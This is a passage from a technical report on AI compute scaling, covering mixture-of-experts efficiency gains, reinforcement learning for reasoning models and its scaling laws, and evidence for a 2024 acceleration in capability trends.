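For the sparser design, the gain grows by about 26% with every tenfold increase in compute, the same rate as in the earlier worked example, where the new recipe had a 10% larger exponent. A mixture-of-experts architecture therefore seems to change the slope of the curve as well as shifting it.

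Most of the runs used to fit this law were no larger than 3 × 10^20 FLOP, but the team also tested it at a larger scale. They trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a seventh of the dense model's compute, and finished with a slightly lower loss. This is good evidence for a gain of about 7× at that scale, but the 11.5× gain at 10^24 FLOP remains an extrapolation.

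Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity lowered the loss by about as much at large compute budgets as at small ones. This indirectly supports the idea that the gain from sparsity grows with scale. The loss curve flattens as compute grows, so achieving the same reduction through compute alone would take more additional compute at a larger budget.

The 20× gain that Krajewski and colleagues calculated at 10^20 FLOP is much harder to reconcile with these results. For a design like theirs, with 1/64 of the expert parameters active, the law from Tian and colleagues gives only 5× to 6×. The teams used different data and dense baselines, and a poorly tuned baseline would inflate the gain. The lower figure is more credible because Tian and colleagues checked their law with a larger pair of models.

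In their reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues based the 2× on several comparisons, one of which found slightly less than 2× for image models and another substantially less for language models. The 2× is compatible with the 7× because the gain depends heavily on the design. At 10^22 FLOP, close to the compute they assumed for 2023, the coarser design in the table gives 2.1×. Forecasters who apply 2× to newer, much sparser models will probably underestimate them. Switching from the coarser design to the finer one at 10^22 FLOP gives a further gain of about 3.5×, so even a curve fitted to early mixture-of-experts models can go out of date.

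Architecture also affects how developers should divide compute between model size and training data. According to fits by Tian and colleagues, the best training set at 10^22 FLOP is about 320 billion tokens for a mixture-of-experts model and 180 billion for a dense one. A developer who applied the dense rule to a mixture-of-experts model would train too large a model on too little text.

### Knowledge and reasoning

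All these laws predict loss, but most forecasts are about test scores. Abnar and colleagues checked whether dense and sparse models with the same pretraining loss also get the same scores. The scores matched on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse than dense models with the same loss on some reading comprehension tests, where the model has to find the answer in a passage.

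One explanation is that total parameters determine how much a model can memorise, while active parameters determine how much computation it can do on each token. A sparse model could then reach the same loss as a dense model with more memorised knowledge but weaker reasoning. According to Abnar and colleagues, *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) found that adding experts kept improving performance on memorisation tasks, while performance on reasoning tasks levelled off and fell behind that of dense models. However, the paper compared models with equal total parameters, which gives the dense model far more compute.

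The evidence for a reasoning deficit at equal loss is therefore fairly weak. Abnar and colleagues caution that their findings may reflect the small scale of their experiments, and reading comprehension is an imperfect test of reasoning. Tian and colleagues' larger sparse model did slightly better on average than its dense counterpart across a set of benchmarks, despite having a seventh of the active parameters. It could still be weaker on particular tasks, but this result makes a large general deficit unlikely.

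Even a small deficit would matter to a forecaster who predicts loss from compute and then scores from loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture barely affects the link between pretraining loss and test loss, and this probably holds for knowledge tests. But for tasks that need more computation per token, a curve fitted to dense models could predict scores that are too high for sparse models, even if the loss forecast is exactly right. Forecasters can check for this by fitting the relationship between loss and scores separately for each kind of task and adding active parameters as an input.

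The deficit may also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. When Abnar and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning first, mixture-of-experts models improved more than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. Each extra token adds computation, which could make up for doing less computation per token. A deficit measured on short answers may therefore overstate the difference between models that reason at length.

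## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers teach them to do this mainly through reinforcement learning. Like better data, distillation and mixture of experts, reinforcement learning changes how much a model gets out of its training compute. It also adds compute that a pretraining curve leaves out, both for the extra stage of training and for each answer the model produces. A model's scores can now rise a long way while its pretraining compute stays the same.

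### Sample, check, reinforce

The training loop needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests. It repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each one a reward, for example +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
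3. The training program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each answer's reward. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that did better than the model's typical attempt.
4. The optimizer makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens in the other answers less probable.

If the model gets 4 out of 16 answers right, the average reward is −0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The reward doesn't identify which reasoning steps were good, but over many problems, the kinds of steps that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

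If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one right answer in only about 15% of groups of 16. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time, so its results depend heavily on pretraining.

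### Compute for training and compute for thinking

The 6ND estimate for pretraining doesn't include the compute that reinforcement learning uses to generate answers. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes another 6N, so generation accounts for roughly a quarter of the total. It takes up a much larger share of the hardware because the model has to produce its tokens one after another. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of their 80 chips to generate answers and 16 to update the model. Reinforcement learning can therefore look much larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

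Early reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

Reinforcement learning also increases inference compute. During R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, this raises the computation per answer from about 4 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 FLOP. The developer or customer pays for the extra computation on every question. A reasoning model also has no single benchmark score, because its score depends on how many reasoning tokens it may generate.

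Training and inference compute can partly replace each other. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems and tested it with up to 1,024 attempts per question. On four of six benchmarks, one attempt by the trained model scored about as well as four attempts by the original. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 33.5% of problems in one attempt, and the original solved 32.3% within four attempts. However, a user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can recognise which answer is correct.

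*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a baseline for judging whether longer thinking uses compute well. It measures performance in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means winning ten times as often as losing. If the best of ten independent answers from a model competes against a single answer from the same model, each of the 11 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one in favor of the group of ten. Independent sampling therefore gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute on any task, as long as someone can pick out the best answer. An agent that gains less than this by working longer is using the extra compute less efficiently than repeated sampling would.

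### The law and its ceiling

Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves during reinforcement learning follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The law applies to one starting model and one set of training problems.

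The team spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on these experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 problems, had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps, and fitted the curve to the average pass rate. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and doesn't follow the curve. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

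The study's longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

These tests are less demanding than they sound. The fitted constants for the longest run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909) imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the forecast covered a rise of at most 3 percentage points. For Scout, the forecast covered at most 6 points. The runs are good evidence that the curve flattens as the formula predicts, but they don't show that someone can find the ceiling from the early part of a run.

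The choice of formula still made a large difference. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered this ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 with or without those hours, close to where the run levelled off.

### Which choices move the ceiling

Some changes to the recipe raise the ceiling, while others mostly help the model approach it faster. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, these changes raised it:

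- **Larger models.** The ceiling was 0.71 for Scout, compared with 0.61 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Scout also overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.
- **Longer answers.** Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645.
- **Larger batches.** Going from 768 answers per step to 2,048 also gave 0.645.
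- **Numerical precision.** The programs that write answers and update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.
- **The loss function.** The model that writes an answer is slightly out of date by the time the optimizer uses it, so the loss has to correct for the difference. DAPO, a common method, ignores some tokens whose probability has changed too much. CISPO keeps them but limits their weight, and reached a much higher ceiling.

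How the team averaged the loss over answers, how they scaled the advantages, and how they scheduled writing and updating mainly affected speed.

The effect of each choice depends on the others, so the division is not strict. When the team reversed one choice at a time in their final recipe, each reversal changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error. This was true even for precision and the loss function, which had mattered a great deal in the simpler starting recipe. On Scout, though, the more precise arithmetic still helped. As with the pretraining ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, a gain measured in one recipe may not carry over to another.

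A training choice that raises a model's maximum performance can look worse in a short test. Based on the fitted constants, after 8,000 GPU-hours the standard batch size had delivered 90% of its total gain, while the larger batch had delivered only 37%. A developer who compared them at that point would have kept the standard size, even though the larger one has a higher maximum.

Some recipes don't follow the curve for long. The team's version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers ran past the length limit. The curve can only rise or level off, so it can't predict such a failure.

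The ceiling also depends on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99, and the correlation strengthened as reinforcement learning compute grew. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and extended it to one with 72 billion. Larger models learned more from the same amount of compute, but the advantage levelled off, and the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. Pretraining compute is therefore still useful for forecasting, but forecasters also need to know how much reinforcement learning followed.

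### Curves that agree early and part later

Two curves with very different ceilings can be almost identical at the start. For example, suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at a pass rate of 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 90%, with B = 0.8 and C_mid = 3,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
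| 250 | 28.0% | 28.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 33.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.5% |
| 2,000 | 46.7% | 49.4% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 70.7% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 86.0% |

Up to 1,000 GPU-hours the curves differ by half a point at most, which ordinary noise would hide. At twice that compute the gap is still under 3 points, but at 100 times it is 26. A forecast can therefore be accurate at 2× even if its estimate of the ceiling is badly wrong. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes the same problem in real runs, where researchers can't identify the ceiling reliably until a run is long enough to level off. It instead uses a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which describes the middle of the curve but doesn't estimate the ceiling.

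In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared both formulas by fitting them to the first 200 steps of training and then continuing to step 350, at almost twice the compute. The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable during the first 200 steps. Beyond that, predictions were reliable for maths benchmarks and average scores, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

Neither formula was better throughout, and a fairly small change in the training problems changed which one worked better. The model trained only on maths followed the straight line more closely. When the team added 5,000 coding problems to the training set, the new model's scores levelled off, and the S-shaped curve predicted them better.

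The early data do little to determine the fitted ceilings for coding. For the model trained on maths, the fit gave a ceiling of 100% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, although the score had risen only from 29.4% to 35.3%. For the model trained on both subjects, the same run gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps.

Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts on problems from the same collection as the training problems, while Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks, some in other subjects. This probably explains much of the difference in reliability. Training on maths lowered some other scores. A curve for maths could not have predicted the changes on a test of using software tools, where the Qwen model's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7% while a Gemma model trained on the same problems improved from 43.3% to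 52.6%.

Longer extrapolation is possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the Elo ratings of game-playing agents rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, which allowed predictions up to 100 times beyond the fitted runs. The raw game scores were too uneven to extrapolate this way. Part of the difficulty with language models may therefore come from how researchers measure progress, but nobody has shown extrapolation over a comparable range for reasoning models.

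### Reasoning measured in pretraining compute

To a forecaster using the older curve from pretraining compute to benchmark scores, the first reasoning models seemed to come from much larger training runs than they did. Anson Ho and Arden Berg at Epoch AI estimated how much larger in 2025. Their method has three steps:

1. Take models from one family without reasoning training, and fit an S-shaped curve from pretraining compute to score on a benchmark.
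2. Find the point on this curve that matches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide by the training compute of the ordinary model from which the developer probably built the reasoning model. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose the models in a family score 30% at 10^24 FLOP and 50% at 10^25. An S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% that passes through both points reaches 70% at 10^26. If reasoning training lifts the 10^25 model to 70%, the gain equals what the curve predicts from 10× more compute.

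The method gave an estimate of about 9× for OpenAI's o1 compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on this test and two maths tests, were mostly between 1× and 100×, with a central figure near 10×. The actual increase in training compute was probably below 20%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could also divide the model's gain between reasoning training and longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because their contributions multiply, a total gain of 10× would mean roughly 3.2× from each.

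The gain varied widely between tasks. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones. Guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction were among the tasks where they gained least. On most of the other benchmarks, they scored more than 5 percentage points higher. Developers can check maths answers automatically, which makes training easier, but benchmarks also tend to use questions with checkable answers, so the share of real work that benefits could be smaller than the roughly 90% of benchmarks that did.

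Epoch AI calls several parts of its own method suspicious, and its 10× figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It had few data points, and some test questions may have leaked into training. It partly guessed which models to pair, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training and that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o. The fitted curve also doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of other improvements. If newer models in a family had better data as well as more compute, the curve underestimates the compute needed to reach a given score and so understates the gain from reasoning.

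High scores cause another problem because the S-shaped curve is nearly flat there, so a small difference in score implies a large difference in gain. In the invented family above, a reasoning model that scores 95% would have a gain of about 3,000×, and one that scores 97% would have a gain of about 13,000×. Developers could not carry out pretraining runs that large anyway, because there isn't enough text.

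The even split is also open to dispute. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and Epoch AI counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a gain from training. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data to compare the models at equal output length instead. In that comparison, the older model falls only slightly below the newer one's trend, and most of the gain comes from chains of thought about 30 times as long. Ord's method better separates training compute from inference compute. But the older model might not have made good use of that much thinking, so part of the gain from longer chains should also be attributed to training.

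### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each new numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times as much compute as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year, but it did better on many tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training offering more improvement per extra dollar. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training $2 million, tripling pretraining raises the total from $202 million to $602 million, while tripling post-training raises it to only $206 million. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.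 Epoch AI estimates from limited data that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5, but larger models take longer to run during reinforcement learning, and the company would have needed more experiments and more good training problems. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something soon, and Epoch AI thinks it responded by scaling up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of progress therefore came from post-training alone.

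Companies also didn't have enough computing power to scale up pretraining while serving customers and running experiments, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI quietly retired GPT-4.5, which had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.

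Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run, so OpenAI did not necessarily use less compute overall. Epoch AI put the company's research and development compute spending at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It later compared three AI companies and found that final runs made up a minority of this spending at each. Pretraining had not necessarily stopped working either. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once the easy gains from post-training had run out.

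### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord argues that those gains, which took little compute, were a one-off. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME accuracy against the logarithm of compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Because the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute.

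In a later chart that fits this pattern, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew about 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and then o3. On other tests, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as Ord's rule predicts for ten times as much reinforcement learning.

Ord then converts this into pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations, improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same step would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

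Poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. The cost of another tenfold increase depends on how large it already is:

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 9.2× |

Ord concludes that developers can afford perhaps one or two more tenfold increases, and that further gains will have to come mainly from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every use.

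In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that more thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs productive. But it doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which rests on slopes read from a few points on one company's charts. Better recipes can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the final recipe's scores rose more than twice as steeply as an older method's, though at far smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it cost so little.

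Epoch AI also expects the cost of reasoning to fall. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. Distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so costs may fall more slowly for real work. Frontier developers also benefit less from the decline because they always pay the initial price.

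Readers raised a more technical objection when Ord posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *How well does RL scale*. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little information the model gets from a single reward at the end of a long answer. One reader pointed out that a constant inefficiency shifts a curve on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the inefficiency grows during training.

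Longer answers could lower the slope. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for R1-Zero, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times as much compute then gives only 10 times as many steps, which halves the slope. Ord accepted that this might explain part of the result. Developers could counter this by limiting the length of answers, as Khatri and colleagues did.

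The same reader guessed that matching a given increase in pretraining compute takes 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. By the reader's guess, gaining the equivalent of a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, compared with 1,000,000 times by Ord's figures. The available evidence doesn't show which is closer, so the millionfold figure deserves little weight.

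Another reply was that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. An older model might never solve certain problems, however long it thinks, so comparing slopes in the range where both methods work misses the main benefit. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer thinking useful, but said users still have to pay for it. In a later comment, he guessed that extra thinking helps less once a chain of thought is longer than the text a model can read at once, about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model must then work from a condensed version.

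### How much compute it takes now

Ord's point about the compute budget depends less on the slopes than the rest of his argument. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can't keep growing much faster than total compute. Developers publish little about reinforcement learning's share, but figures from 2025 suggest that it rose very quickly. The share was 3.75% for R1-Zero. xAI's chart from the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning and pretraining used about equal compute for that model. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were not far off.

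In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months, and said such growth could not last much more than a year. If reinforcement learning compute had kept growing at that rate after equaling Grok 4's pretraining compute in July 2025, it would be almost 20,000 times that amount by December 2026, which no developer could afford.

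Reinforcement learning compute that grows tenfold every four months grows a thousandfold in a year, while compute for the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. If scores rise with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly gain from scaling it by more than three-quarters. Extending a trend from 2024 and 2025 could therefore overstate later gains, although better training problems and recipes could make up some of the difference, and larger pretraining runs would raise the ceiling again.

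## Finding the 2024 break in capability trends

If reinforcement learning lets scores rise without larger pretraining runs, AI capability trends should change at about the time developers adopted it. They do change in 2024. There is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence for when and why.

### Fitting a line with a bend

A trend line that can bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the size of the bend can be zero. A closer fit is therefore not enough to show a break. One way to test for a break is to penalise the line for each extra constant it uses.

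Epoch AI found the break in its capabilities index (ECI), using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a line with one bend to only the 17 models that had set a new record on release. A program tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points per year until that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards.

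The bent line scored better than the straight one under two standard penalties for extra constants, with evidence ratios of 13.5 and 5.7. Resampling the models gave 90% intervals of 1.3× to 3.1× for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one, so it couldn't rule out smooth acceleration with no break.

### Eight curves and four records

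Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested a wider range of curves on four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task can take skilled people before a model's success rate falls to 50%
- an index combining several maths benchmarks
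- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems

The simplest of the eight curves was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The others were a line that could bend once, a slightly accelerating line, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

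Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. A curve that follows noise too closely does badly on this test. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used data up to June 2024.

Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These results held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. But several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

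The test was also easier than a real forecast. Epoch AI checked the fitted slopes against later data, but it already knew about reasoning models when it chose the curves. A forecaster in June 2024 would probably not have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

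The three measures that accelerated mostly cover maths and programming. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on work whose answers are harder to check. It also says there is no clean split between reasoning models and other models. Within a few months, developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning, and a trend line can't separate the effects of these changes.

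### Two estimates of the speed-up

With data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the ECI again and got 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. These figures resemble the earlier 15.5 and 8.3 but measure something different:

| | One line with a bend | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rate | 8.3 points a year, all record-setting models before April 2024 | 6 points a year, record-setting models without reasoning |
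| Faster rate | 15.5 points a year, all record-setting models after April 2024 | 14 points a year, record-setting reasoning models |
| Period | December 2021 to December 2025 | March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Sudden jump | Not possible | Possible |

The two lines overlap from September 2024 to February 2025. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out that February, as a reasoning model. The slower line therefore has no data for the past 21 months, and nobody knows whether models without reasoning would have stayed on it.

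### Has the faster line held?

The line for reasoning models ends with Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026. No model released in July or August beat that score, though the line, if extended, reaches about 165 by the start of September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September, almost exactly on the line.

In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The line predicted about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so the score is at the upper edge. However, Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method. The change moved scores by only about one point on average, but Astra's score has risen three points since September, to 169. If Fable 5.2 gained as much from the revision, it would have scored about 171 on the scale used to fit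 the line, well inside the interval.

The faster line has therefore held for at least five months beyond the data used to fit it. The latest score, from Fable 5.2, suggests that progress may have sped up further, but Bogaart and her co-authors point out that this is only one data point.

### Did reasoning models cause the break?

The fitted break came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and its 90% interval ends in August. The acceleration therefore seems to have started earlier than expected if reasoning models caused it.

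Part of the explanation is that the two segments of a bent line must meet, so the line can't show a sudden jump in scores. When scores jump and then rise faster, the best-fitting bend usually comes before the jump. Epoch AI's separate lines are almost five points apart on the day o1-preview came out, and they cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A single bent line could therefore put the break in spring 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

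The exact date is also hard to determine from the record. With the bend fixed at 12 September 2024, the same 17 scores give slopes of about 9 points a year before it and 17 after, and the squared error is only about 15% larger. Epoch AI found a later break in METR's time horizon, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

One early score in the data behind the April date also looks wrong. The data list Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, at 132 in May 2024. Epoch AI's newer table lists the May version at 127 and a September version at 133, so the older table probably put the later version's score under the earlier date. Correcting this moves the best-fitting break by only a few weeks.

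A more serious objection is that models without reasoning also sped up. These are the Epoch AI scores for those that set a record within that group:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, new version | September 2024 | 132.7 |
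| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, new version | February 2025 | 135.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The top score hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. A straight line fitted to the scores from Claude 3 Opus onwards rises by about 11 points a year. The slope of 6 points a year is lower mainly because it includes the flat year. The reasoning models' 14 points a year is only about 1.3 times as fast as 11.

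Starting the line at the end of a flat period exaggerates its slope. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. The later models may have used some of the same methods as reasoning models, such as more reinforcement learning. Still, progress very likely picked up before developers released any reasoning models.

The evidence that reasoning training caused the jump is better. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3. R1 scored 139.7 and V3 scored 133.1, with intervals that don't overlap. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took only about 18% more training compute than V3. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained less, scoring just one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released a month earlier.

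OpenAI's pretraining losses also suggest that the 2024 break came from something other than pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from its codebase. The loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the fitted break in February 2026, then fell about seven times as fast. The fit allowed only one break, so it could have missed a small change in 2024, but a large one would be visible. OpenAI's best scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 without a large change in how fast the loss fell.

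### One break per company

The industry-wide trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts, argues that the 2024 break occurred in OpenAI's models and showed up in the industry trend because OpenAI overtook its competitors and set most of the records. On this account, Anthropic's models had a similar break only in late 2025.

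Epoch AI's September data are largely consistent with this. OpenAI's best score rose by only 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and then by almost 8 points in five weeks with o1-mini. From o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, it rose by about 16 points a year. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026.

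These staggered dates are evidence against causes that would affect every company at once, such as a change in the index itself. They don't clearly support reasoning as the cause, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its speed-up. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. That would fit the dates, but no one can check it unless Anthropic publishes its reinforcement learning compute.

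### What a point on the index means

All these rates assume that a point means the same thing everywhere on the index. Epoch AI's maths index shows where the points come from. It assumes that a model answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. A program finds the values that best match all the results. The ECI applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

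The results determine the order of the models fairly well, but the spacing between them depends on the assumed S-shaped curve. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale and fit the same results equally well. If a point above about 137 represented less than half as much ability as a point below 137, the difference between 6 and 14 points a year would disappear.

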